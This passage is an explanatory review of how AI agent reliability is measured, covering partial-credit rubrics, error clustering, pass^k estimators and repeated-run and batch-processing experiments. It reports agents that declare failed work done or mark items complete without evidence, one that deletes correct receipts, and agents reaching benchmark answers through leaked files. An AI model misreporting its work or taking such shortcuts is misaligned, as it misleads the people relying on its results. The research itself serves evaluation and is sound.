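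These caps determined fewer scores than the gates did. Of 270 test runs of agents that the builders wrote from scratch, 157 scored zero at a gate, nearly all because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. A language model graded the other 113. A cap applied in 33 of those but set the final score in only 15, or 13% of the graded runs. In the other 18, the work scored below the cap anyway.

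Wang and colleagues give a worked example of scoring from a different task, in which an agent had to resume interrupted work safely. The rubric has five dimensions, each with its own caps, and five required outcomes. The agent achieved none of the required outcomes, so the caps limited its total to 10 out of 100. It scored 4, including 2 points for honestly reporting that it was blocked. For most purposes, that is equivalent to the zero it would have received under an all-or-nothing rule.

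### Small error rates across many requirements

If an agent meets each of m requirements with probability q, and errors on different requirements are independent, it gets the whole artefact right with probability q^m. With twenty requirements the results are:

| Success on each requirement | Artefacts fully correct |
|---|---|
| 98% | 66.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |
| 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 99.95% | 99.0% |

At 98%, another 27% of artefacts break exactly one requirement and 6% break more. So about four in five failures would break only one requirement, though real failures may not follow this pattern.

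The number of requirements matters as much as the agent's accuracy. If the agent meets each independent requirement 98% of the time, splitting the same job into forty requirements instead of twenty lowers the share of fully correct artefacts from 67% to 45%. An all-or-nothing score from a test with seven requirements per task is therefore a poor guide to how the agent would do on a test with forty.

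Errors are rarely independent, and for a given success rate on each requirement, more artefacts are fully correct when errors occur together. With twenty requirements at 98% each, the share of fully correct artefacts can range from 60% to 98%. It is 98% if all twenty requirements always fail together, and 60% if no artefact has more than one error, because the errors then fall on 20 × 2% = 40% of artefacts.

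In a more realistic case, one invoice in ten is a poor scan. Suppose the agent gets each field right 85% of the time on the poor scans and 99.4% of the time on the rest, which averages 98%. It then gets 80% of invoices entirely right, compared with 67% if field errors were independent. Multiplying average field accuracies would understate the agent's success rate and hide the fact that nearly all the poor scans need checking.

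Even when requirements are independent, the tests for them can be related, because one mistake can fail several tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a programming task with 20 listed requirements and 137 hidden tests. A model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which broke one requirement and failed 16 tests. It met 95% of the requirements and passed 88% of the tests. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed in effect applies a weighted rubric, in which each requirement's weight depends on how many tests happened to be written for it.

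### Yield on a production line

First-pass yield, also called first-time yield, is the share of units that come through a manufacturing step correctly without repair. *Main calculations regarding The Voice of the Process in SixSigma*, Cano's documentation for a quality-control software package, gives the formula as (total − scrap − rework) / total. Rolled throughput yield is the product of these yields over all the steps in a process.

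In an example from Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a factory prints 1,000 labels and 950 are acceptable. It laminates those, leaving 800 good ones, then cuts them, leaving 700. The steps yield 95%, 84% and 88%, and the product of these, the rolled throughput yield, is 70%. Course notes from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) describe a ten-step process in which each step yields between 82% and 95%, and the rolled throughput yield is 27.1%.

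In the label example, each step's yield is measured only on the labels that survived the previous step, so the product must equal 700 out of 1,000 whether or not the steps are independent. An office could do the same with invoices by measuring the accuracy of the tax code only on entries that were correct up to that point. If it instead measures each field's accuracy over all entries and multiplies the results, it assumes that errors in different fields are independent.

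The FIU notes also estimate a step's yield from the average number of defects per unit, as e^(−defects per unit). An artefact with twenty requirements, each with a 2% error rate, has 0.4 defects on average, and e^(−0.4) is 67%, the same as before. This formula assumes that defects are scattered at random. If 100 invoices have 40 defects and all 40 are on two invoices, 98% of the invoices are clean, not the 67% the formula gives.

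The Pyzdek Institute glossary defines first-time yield as the share of units that pass an inspection and doesn't mention repairs, so a repaired unit could count as a success. According to iSixSigma, a high total yield alongside a low rolled throughput yield is a sign of heavy rework. Suppose an agent enters 80 of 100 invoices correctly and clerks fix the other 20. The first-pass yield is 80%, and the clerks' corrections raise the final yield to 100%.

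### Scoring a batch

Over many batches, the item and batch scores from the ten-invoice example become the shares of items and batches that are clean. A tester can also report the expected number of defects, which is the sum of the probabilities that the agent breaks each requirement on each item. Another summary is the number of broken requirements on the worst item.

Three hypothetical batches each contain 50 invoices with twelve requirements per invoice, or 600 requirements per batch. In the first, the agent misread the rule for dates and entered every invoice date wrongly, making 50 errors. In the second, 50 errors fall at random. In the third, five illegible invoices have ten errors each.

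| | One misread rule | Random errors | Five illegible invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 550 of 600 | 550 of 600 | 550 of 600 |
| Clean items | 0 of 50 | about 17 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Errors on the worst item | 1 | usually 3 or 4 | 10 |
| Clean batch | No | No | No |

The batch with no clean items may be the easiest to fix. Anyone who checks the date on any one invoice will find the mistake, and one bulk edit can correct all 50. The five illegible invoices have to be retyped, and a clerk who opens one invoice at random has only a 10% chance of finding one of them.

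Shared causes also mean that the share of clean items doesn't determine the share of clean batches. Suppose an agent processes invoices in batches of 50 and gets 99% of them right, and each failure is one wrong field. If failures are independent, about 61% of batches (0.99^50) are entirely clean. If the agent instead misreads a rule in one batch out of a hundred and gets every invoice in it wrong, 99% of batches are clean. The expected number of defects is 0.5 per batch in both cases, because expected numbers add up whether or not the errors are related. That figure is enough for a firm to budget for corrections, but a firm that has to sign off whole batches also needs to know how the errors are correlated.

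### Faults that no single item contains

Faults other than an unsubmitted form can also spoil a batch in which every item is correct. If the agent enters ten invoices correctly and then enters one of them again, all eleven records match their source documents, so checking each one would give a score of 100% even though the supplier gets paid twice. A summary total can also be wrong when every line is right, and purchases that are each acceptable can together exceed a budget. A batch rule therefore needs extra factors, so that the batch is clean only if every item is clean, there are no duplicates, the totals agree and the cumulative limits hold.

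Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, argue that more accurate checks on single steps can't catch such faults, because no single step contains the evidence. They distinguish four kinds:

- In a cumulative sum violation, nobody checks the total. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90.
- In threshold laundering, the check comes too early. An insurer refers any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The file shows $210,000 when the check runs, and a later document adds $75,000.
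- In authority creep, earlier steps change the count that triggers a review. An application starts with four irregularities, and three or more require escalation. One step resolves an address mismatch, another removes a loss as a duplicate and a third judges a discrepancy immaterial, so the final check sees one.
- In context collapse, each step summarises the previous summary. Five facts in the original application support a referral, but only one reaches the reviewer, who approves it.

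Each kind of failure needs a different fix. The spending limit needs a new check on the running total, while the insurer only has to repeat its existing check on the final figure. For authority creep, the final check must trace its count back to the original evidence. Someone must compare the decision with the original application to catch context collapse.

The paper, three of whose four authors have addresses at runctrl.ai, reports no experiments and uses invented examples, so it offers no evidence of how often agents break policies in these ways. Arithmetic is enough to confirm the breaches in the spending and loss examples, since $270 exceeds $250 and $285,000 exceeds $250,000. The other two examples depend on judgement, because a discrepancy may really be immaterial. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that a checker built on a similar language model might accept the original mistake.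 They also note that cumulative checks fail if the records split one party into several. An office that lists a supplier under two names could miss both a duplicate invoice and a breached limit.

### The argument over partial credit

One argument for partial credit is that developers can't tell what to fix from a bare "fail". Another is that all-or-nothing scoring can let a trivial requirement decide the result. For example, most offices would rather receive an entry without its scan than no entry, but all-or-nothing scoring would fail both.

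Partial credit also helps with training. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Mehta and colleagues used, a model attempts each task eight times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. With pass/fail scoring and a success probability of q, the chance of this is q^8 + (1 − q)^8, which is 43% when q is 10% and 66% when q is 5%. Partial credit can still rank eight failed attempts by how much of the task each one got right.

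Mehta and colleagues trained the model on 1,700 tasks with this kind of score, and it improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside tests they ran. They did only one training run, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit rather than the tasks themselves.

A clerk can fix an entry with three slips in a few minutes, which is another argument for scoring entries by the share of requirements they meet, but the clerk has to know which entries to fix. If nothing flags the faulty ones, the office must check every entry, which takes nearly as long when the average entry meets 95% of its requirements as when it meets 80%.

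The main objection is that a useless artefact can score well. A payment file with nineteen correct fields and the wrong bank account number meets 95% of its requirements. Averages make this harder to see. On Claw-Eval's 38 advice tasks, the model Nemotron 3 Super had an average score of 56.2%, yet there was no task that it passed in all three trials. A reader who mistook the average for a success rate would expect the model to handle more than half the clients properly.

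Partial credit can deal with this through weights, caps and gates, but only for faults that someone foresaw. For example, a gate on the account number would give the payment file zero. The size of a cap is also a matter of judgement. AgentSWE caps the score at 45 for a translation that reverses the meaning of a passage and at 35 for one that leaves out a quarter of the text, but someone relying on a translated safety warning might well prefer the omission to the reversal.

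Another objection to partial credit is that an agent can earn it for new work while breaking something that used to be right. To prevent this, Mehta and colleagues score a program by the fraction of requested checks it passes, but give it zero if it fails any test of existing behaviour. A program that passes 3 of 12 requested checks without breaking anything scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing functions scores zero. They use this score only for training, and report the finished model's results as pass@1.

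## Experiments that run the same task many times

τ-bench, from 2024, was the best-known early test to repeat its tasks. GPT-4o was far less likely to complete a retail task eight times in a row than once. Later experiments with newer models and more trials still find such a drop, and its size differs greatly between models with nearly the same average success rate.

### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

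Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified repeatedly, pairing each of three models with each of two scaffolds. They ran each of the six pairs at two temperatures, zero and the setting that the model's developers recommend. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 software issues ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An attempt counted as a fix if it passed hidden unit tests.

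The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% on the nano-agent scaffold. A team that ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a three-point improvement. The gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation, which the table gives after each average, is a better guide to the noise in one run.

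| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

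Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six pairs, even though always picking the most likely continuation might be expected to make every run the same. The spread grew for four of the pairs, but this may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 on one scaffold and 15 points lower on the other.

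Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than a spread of one or two points in the overall score suggests. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with both passes and failures across five attempts, which was 37.4%. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so the mixed share was 27.1%. The overall score stays fairly steady because the tasks an agent gains by chance in one run roughly offset the ones it loses.

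*AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its developers ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of a scenario and a user persona. The overall quality index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94, but just 15 combinations passed formal verification all five times. One always failed, and results for the other 16, half of the total, changed from run to run, although the paper describes the instability as concentrated in a small set of cases. The developers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to be inconsistent, so the proportion could be lower for a stronger model.

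Retries helped most for Devstral-2 with the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0, where five attempts raised the success rate by 24.9 points, from 35.4% to 60.3%. With the nano-agent scaffold, the same model reached 63.8% in one attempt. Switching scaffolds therefore raised the success rate slightly more than making four extra attempts and always selecting a successful one.

### How identical runs come apart

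Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At ordinary temperatures the model chooses each token partly at random, so two runs of the same task soon differ. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, runs first differed at a median of the fifth token. At temperature 0 the median was the 56th token, still less than 1% of the way through a typical run.

Rounding is one reason runs differ even at temperature 0. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference rarely matters unless two candidate tokens are almost tied, in which case it can change which one the model picks. From then on, the model is continuing a different text. Tools can also make runs differ, for instance through timing.

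Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens were identical in both runs. Then the model wrote that it would search for the Paginator class in one run, and that it would check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and found the right place to look, but inserted the new code at the wrong point and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and fixed the issue.

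This shows that a trivial difference in wording can precede opposite results, but not that early differences usually matter. Runs nearly always diverged early, yet Devstral-2 on nano-agent got the same result in all five attempts on 73% of tasks. Presumably, on many tasks, either most routes lead to success or none do. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify small differences, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

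The three models are also well behind the best ones now available. Both scaffolds kept the full history of each run, whereas many commercial agents summarise the older part of a long conversation to save space. Summarising can also cause two runs to diverge, and the experiment did not measure this effect.

### Twenty attempts at 507 office tasks

The tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) are much closer to refunds and claim forms than coding issues are. The team, from Microsoft and four American universities, built a test environment called Thinkingbox and wrote 507 tasks for five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk.

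Each trial starts with a fresh copy of the organisation's databases. The agent gets a policy manual and a set of tools, and talks to a customer or employee played by a second language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The opening request is always the same, but the simulated person holds back some facts until the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the databases with the one correct final state. Any wrong value, missing change or extra change, such as a duplicate support ticket, fails the whole trial. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also pass a check by a language model, for example to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel.

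Eighteen models each attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 trials per model. The table sorts the tasks by how often five of the models passed them.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
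| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |

Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%, passing 241 tasks in all 20 trials. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not have done so on any task. Its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, with the 106 it never passed accounting for 62% of its failed trials.

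Kimi-K3 had a pass@1 of 57.37% and a pass^20 of 17.60%. The 31 tasks it never passed account for only 14% of its failures. Nearly all the rest were on the 408 tasks it passed on some attempts but not others.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are real counterparts to agents B and A, respectively, from the earlier example. Their averages differ by less than a point, well within the uncertainty of the test. A company with a fixed list of 507 procedures could give GPT-6 Astra the 231 that it always completed and keep the rest for its staff. It could give Kimi-K3 only 68 on the same basis. But if the company had an inexpensive and reliable way to check each result, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice, because it succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

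The failures also cluster by type of work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of trials at the shop and 50% at the booking company. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% at the shop but only 8% at the car insurer, so a firm that had tested it only on orders and refunds would not have learned how often it fails on claims.

Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 of the models to see how many looked like successes. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally and declared the work done. In 67%, it also had changed at least one record and received no error in the last response from its tools, so a supervisor who judged by those signs would have mistaken these trials for successes. Comparing the databases showed a wrong value in 78% of the failed trials, an unintended extra change in 43% and a missing change in 25%. Many trials had more than one of these errors.

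### What pass^20 means with exactly 20 trials

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although it passed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts. Their figure is higher because they used the plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. A task passed on 19 of 20 attempts therefore counts as 0.95^20, or about 0.36, of a task. With exactly 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed on every attempt, so the same task adds nothing to it.

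The researchers acknowledge that the plug-in estimate is biased, but they chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task a model fails even once, so it can't distinguish between weaker models. Distinguishing between them is a reasonable aim, but the plug-in estimate gives Grok-4.3 a published pass^20 of 0.72%, although the model passed no task all 20 times.

Claude Opus 5's 47.53% seems to come from the other method, counting tasks with perfect records, since it matches 241/507. Under the plug-in formula, even one task with 17 to 19 successes would have raised the figure, and the model passed 160 tasks on some runs but not others, at an average rate of about 60%. The published comparison with Kimi-K3 therefore probably mixes two estimators. Counting perfect records for both models gives 47.5% and 13.4%, a gap of 34 points instead of 30. Claude Opus 5 still ranks higher, but the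 task counts are better for close comparisons between models.

### Variation that comes from the test

Some of the variation between trials comes from changes in the simulated customer's wording. This makes the test more realistic, since real customers also vary their wording. It is more of a problem if the simulated customer makes things up. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for contradicting the known facts or adding an unsupported claim that could affect the task. Human reviewers then checked a sample of 60 flagged replies and 60 cleared ones. They confirmed only about half of the flags but agreed with the models on all 60 cleared replies.

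The rate of flagged replies was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 24% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Part of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may therefore come from the customer, although the human reviewers didn't check the rates for individual models.

Software faults can also make a run fail. Li and colleagues count an error in the model provider's service as a failed trial. By contrast, the method in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and first removes runs that failed because of the infrastructure, identified by signs such as exhausted credit, a crashed test environment or an agent that never used a tool. This can misclassify runs, since an agent that never used a tool might have lost its connection or given up.

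Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential support cases from real organisations and replaced all the records with invented ones. They don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work. They kept only tasks with a single correct final state, and the simulated customer stays patient and doesn't deliberately misremember anything or change its mind.

### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

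pass^k falls when an agent is erratic, but it also falls when the agent is consistently bad. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency alone. Their team at Princeton University runs each task K times and calculates

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same result, whether they all pass or all fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this definition.

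Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures. The consistency score combines it with comparisons of the actions an agent takes in different runs, their order, and how much time and money the agent uses. A robustness score shows how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. A predictability score compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but serious harm. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it is more useful on its own to anyone mainly interested in repeated success.

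The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times at temperature 0 where the model supported that setting. The tasks were the 165 in the validation set of GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

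Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Weak models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest consistency score, 0.55.

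Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, outcome consistency typically either rose steadily or fell steadily, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues had thought that results might vary most on the middle level, where tasks are neither easy nor hopeless. For most models, the time and money that an agent used became less predictable on harder tasks.

The formula doesn't completely separate consistency from accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%, so a very accurate agent always scores high. Using five runs per task also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because on some tasks at least four of the five runs will have the same result by chance.

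### A correction to the formula

The first version of the study had an error in this measure. It divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers used the variance formula that divides by K − 1 instead of K. The ratio therefore came to 5/4 for every task with mixed results, and the software set the resulting −0.25 to zero. An agent that passed a task four times out of five got the same score as one that passed it three times. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the published version uses the formula above.

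The old score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The scores on Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* all match multiples of 1/26, which suggests that they still follow the old formula. If so, agents with 80.8% and 59.2% accuracy each got the same result in all five runs on 17 of the 26 tasks, while one with 78.5% accuracy did so on only 13.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, a post about the draft. The tracker now shows 55% to 87%. The correction can only have raised scores, but the team also added newer models. It found that agents had been able to reach the answers to GAIA questions, either through a file in the test environment or through copies online, and closed those routes before producing the new results.

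### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Rabanser and colleagues raise the main objections themselves, including that reliability will follow once models are accurate enough. They accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that two equally accurate agents can still fail in very different ways. Thinkingbox supports the latter point, since GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ so much at almost the same accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes the same case for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. Accuracy on CORE-Bench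 is now too high to separate the best agents, so the paper recommends measuring consistency, among other things, to keep the test useful.

The accuracy an agent needs is a matter of judgement. The Princeton researchers think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that. For less serious work, a firm might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable.

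They also concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

That reasoning also affects the comparison with accuracy. On the tracker, the least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69. The top-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy is 58 points higher and reliability only 18, which looks like a large lag. But the weaker agent's reliability was only 31 points short of perfect to begin with. Measured by the remaining shortfall, the better agent has 70% fewer failures and 58% less unreliability, and most of the lag disappears. (These are two agents on one leaderboard, of course, and not a trend over time.)

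The predictability score, by contrast, may count some gains in accuracy as gains in reliability. It depends on the squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result, so an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. There is strong evidence that accuracy and consistency differ, but the claim that one lags behind the other depends on the choice of scale and on how the twelve measures are combined. The 26 airline tasks are also too few to detect small improvements.

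### Repeated tasks and new inputs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats one coding task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model, and measures quality on a continuous scale instead of as pass or fail. This design can show in detail how much the quality of work on one task varies, but not whether the agent would do as well on a different task.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, reports three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 26 of its tasks. Resampling the three runs within each task gave a narrow 95% interval for the average score, from 0.305 to 0.326. According to the paper, this interval doesn't predict the result of a new complete run, even on the same tasks. It describes the uncertainty in an average of three runs, and a single run will usually vary more.

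Real inputs vary in ways that rerunning the same task does not test. The Princeton team tested a mild kind of variation by having a language model reword each task five ways without changing its meaning. On the Princeton University tracker, accuracy on the reworded tasks was between 76% and 96% of accuracy on the originals, depending on the agent. When the team made tools fail at random, agents kept between 81% and 100% of their accuracy, and most kept at least 95%. Several agents therefore lost more accuracy from rewording than from tool failures, and even perfect scores on one phrasing would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording.

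A new invoice can differ from the last one in more than its phrasing. For example, it may leave out the purchase-order number or include a discount that the firm's rules don't mention. Rerunning the old invoice, however many times, won't show how the agent handles those differences.

Repeating a task also doesn't reveal requirements that the grader fails to check. The script that ignores the expense account would give the agent a pass^20 of 100% even if it filed the printer cartridges under the wrong account in all 20 runs.

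## Experiments on long runs of similar items

When an agent processes invoices in a batch rather than in separate trials, a mistake on one can spread to later entries and the final totals. The agent also has a record of its earlier work, including any errors, which may influence what it does next. It must track which invoices it has done and decide when to stop, whereas in separate trials the tester's software gives it each invoice.

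### A hundred repetitive jobs

OS-Marathon, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2026 and later revised, tests agents on this kind of work. Its 100 tasks include filing an expense report from a folder of receipts, marking a class's exam papers and filling in an insurance claim from a set of bookings. Each takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. The instruction gives only the overall goal, so the agent has to work out what to do with each document. Five people who hadn't helped build the tasks also did them under the same conditions.

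| | Fields correct | Items fully correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.38% | 80.52% | 82.62% |
| GPT-5.4 with native computer use | 68.29% | 51.39% | 11.53% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.50% | 23.44% | 2.78% |
| UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.90% | 16.36% | 0.56% |

"Native computer use" means the model operates the mouse and keyboard itself, without a separate planning program. Five other agents finished no tasks. The scores are probably out of date because OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4, but the gap between the columns is still informative. GPT-5.4 got more than half the items right and only about one task in nine.

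The gap between field accuracy and whole-task accuracy was wider on longer tasks. On tasks that people finish within 100 steps, GPT-5.4 got 70.1% of fields and 16.2% of whole tasks right. On tasks of 100 to 200 steps, its field accuracy fell only to 66.5%, but its whole-task accuracy fell by more than half, to 6.8%.

Accuracy also depended on the software. GPT-5.4 got 66.5% of items right in web forms, 29.0% in spreadsheets and 24.0% in documents. Wu and colleagues think web forms are easier because they limit what an agent can change and usually let it undo a mistake. In a spreadsheet, one stray drag can ruin rows that the agent had already filled in correctly.

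### How errors cluster for people and agents

The five human evaluators got 80.5% of single items right and completed 83% of whole tasks. If their errors had been independent, only 52% of three-item batches and 34% of five-item batches would have been free of mistakes. Their errors must therefore have been concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because someone who misreads a form's rules will misread them for every item.

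GPT-5.4's errors look more scattered. It got 51.4% of items right, so if its errors were independent, it would get 14% of three-item batches and 4% of five-item batches fully correct, before counting any mistakes in the closing steps. Its actual rate was 11.5%. A supervisor could expect to correct nearly all of the agent's batches but fewer than half of the human ones.

Wu and colleagues report that people passed 82.62% of whole tasks but only 80.52% of items, and don't explain the difference. The rate for whole tasks can't be higher than the rate for items if a task passes only when all its items do and every task counts equally. They may have pooled the items, which gives long batches more weight, or checked whole tasks less strictly. The figures for OpenCUA-7B, a weaker agent, have a similar inconsistency on note-taking tasks, with 20.84% of items correct but only 15.86% of fields. The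 exact gaps are therefore unreliable, though the difference between people and GPT-5.4 is probably too large for weighting alone to explain.

### Losing the place

Wu and colleagues describe three ways in which agents that can handle a single item lose track of the batch:

- They take documents in no fixed order, which makes it hard to tell whether any are left.
- They stop early. After one invoice, the screen may show "Invoice submitted successfully", and the agent can take this to mean that the whole job is finished.
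- They skip closing steps that the instruction didn't spell out, such as filling in a summary of expenses by category.

In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five documents, then started an email to send the form. It put the subject line in the address field, attached nothing and never sent the message.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software and entered its own agent in the test. Of the 226 tasks, 50 involve copying data between screens or applying one procedure to many records. Agents often lost track of their progress and repeated steps or left items out. Some "corrected" text while copying it, and some invented values for fields that should have stayed blank.

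The paper reports the agents' scores on those 50 tasks only in combination with 40 tasks in imitations of business software such as SAP and Workday. Five agents completed 9% to 19% of this complex group, compared with 67% to 85% of simple tasks such as picking a date. People new to the applications completed 53% of the copying tasks. That is a harsh measure of copying ability, because they also had to type their results in a strict data format, and one mistake anywhere failed the whole task.

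Cristescu and colleagues call the drop in agents' success from simple to complex tasks a "capability cliff" and attribute it to fundamental limits in how agents are built. Task length alone could account for much of the drop. Simple tasks take a person 5.6 steps on average, and complex ones take 41.4. The best agent, UiPath's own with GPT-5, completed 84.8% of the simple tasks. At the same error rate per step, it would have completed about 30% of the complex tasks, but it completed 19.4%. People also did worse than this calculation predicts, completing 61% of the complex tasks instead of 86%, so the steps in those tasks were probably harder for everyone.

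### Splitting a batch among several agents

UiPath's researchers suggest dividing complex jobs into simple steps that agents can already do reliably. UiPath sells automation software, so the advice suits its business, but it also seems sensible. Wu and colleagues tried a version of it. One agent planned the work, a new agent handled each item, and another carried out the final steps. Because a program moved the work from one item to the next, no single agent could abandon the batch halfway.

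Even so, with Agent S2.5 and GPT-5, the share of items entered correctly dropped from 25.3% to 16.0%, and the share of fields from 33.9% to 29.1%. In one expense report, the first four items went well. The fifth agent wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were incorrect and deleted them. It then looked for the originals in the wrong folder, couldn't find them and reported failure. The sixth agent started with a form that had every number field filled in but no receipts. It had no record of what had happened, so it uploaded a receipt and declared its item complete.

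This is evidence against splitting a job among agents that share one form and don't know about each other's mistakes. It doesn't rule out splitting in general. For example, the experiment didn't test restoring the form to its last good state whenever an agent reports failure.

Showing the agent how to do the work helped more. Wu and colleagues recorded a person handling a few items and let the agent look up the relevant part of the recording at each step. This raised the share of correct items from 25.3% to 41.2% for a single agent, but from 16.0% to only 27.4% when the work was split.

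### Accuracy as the number of items grows

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the case where every step has the same, independent chance p of being right. The number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore lets the agent handle a batch about ten times as long.

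They then tested whether p stays the same. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the turns went on.

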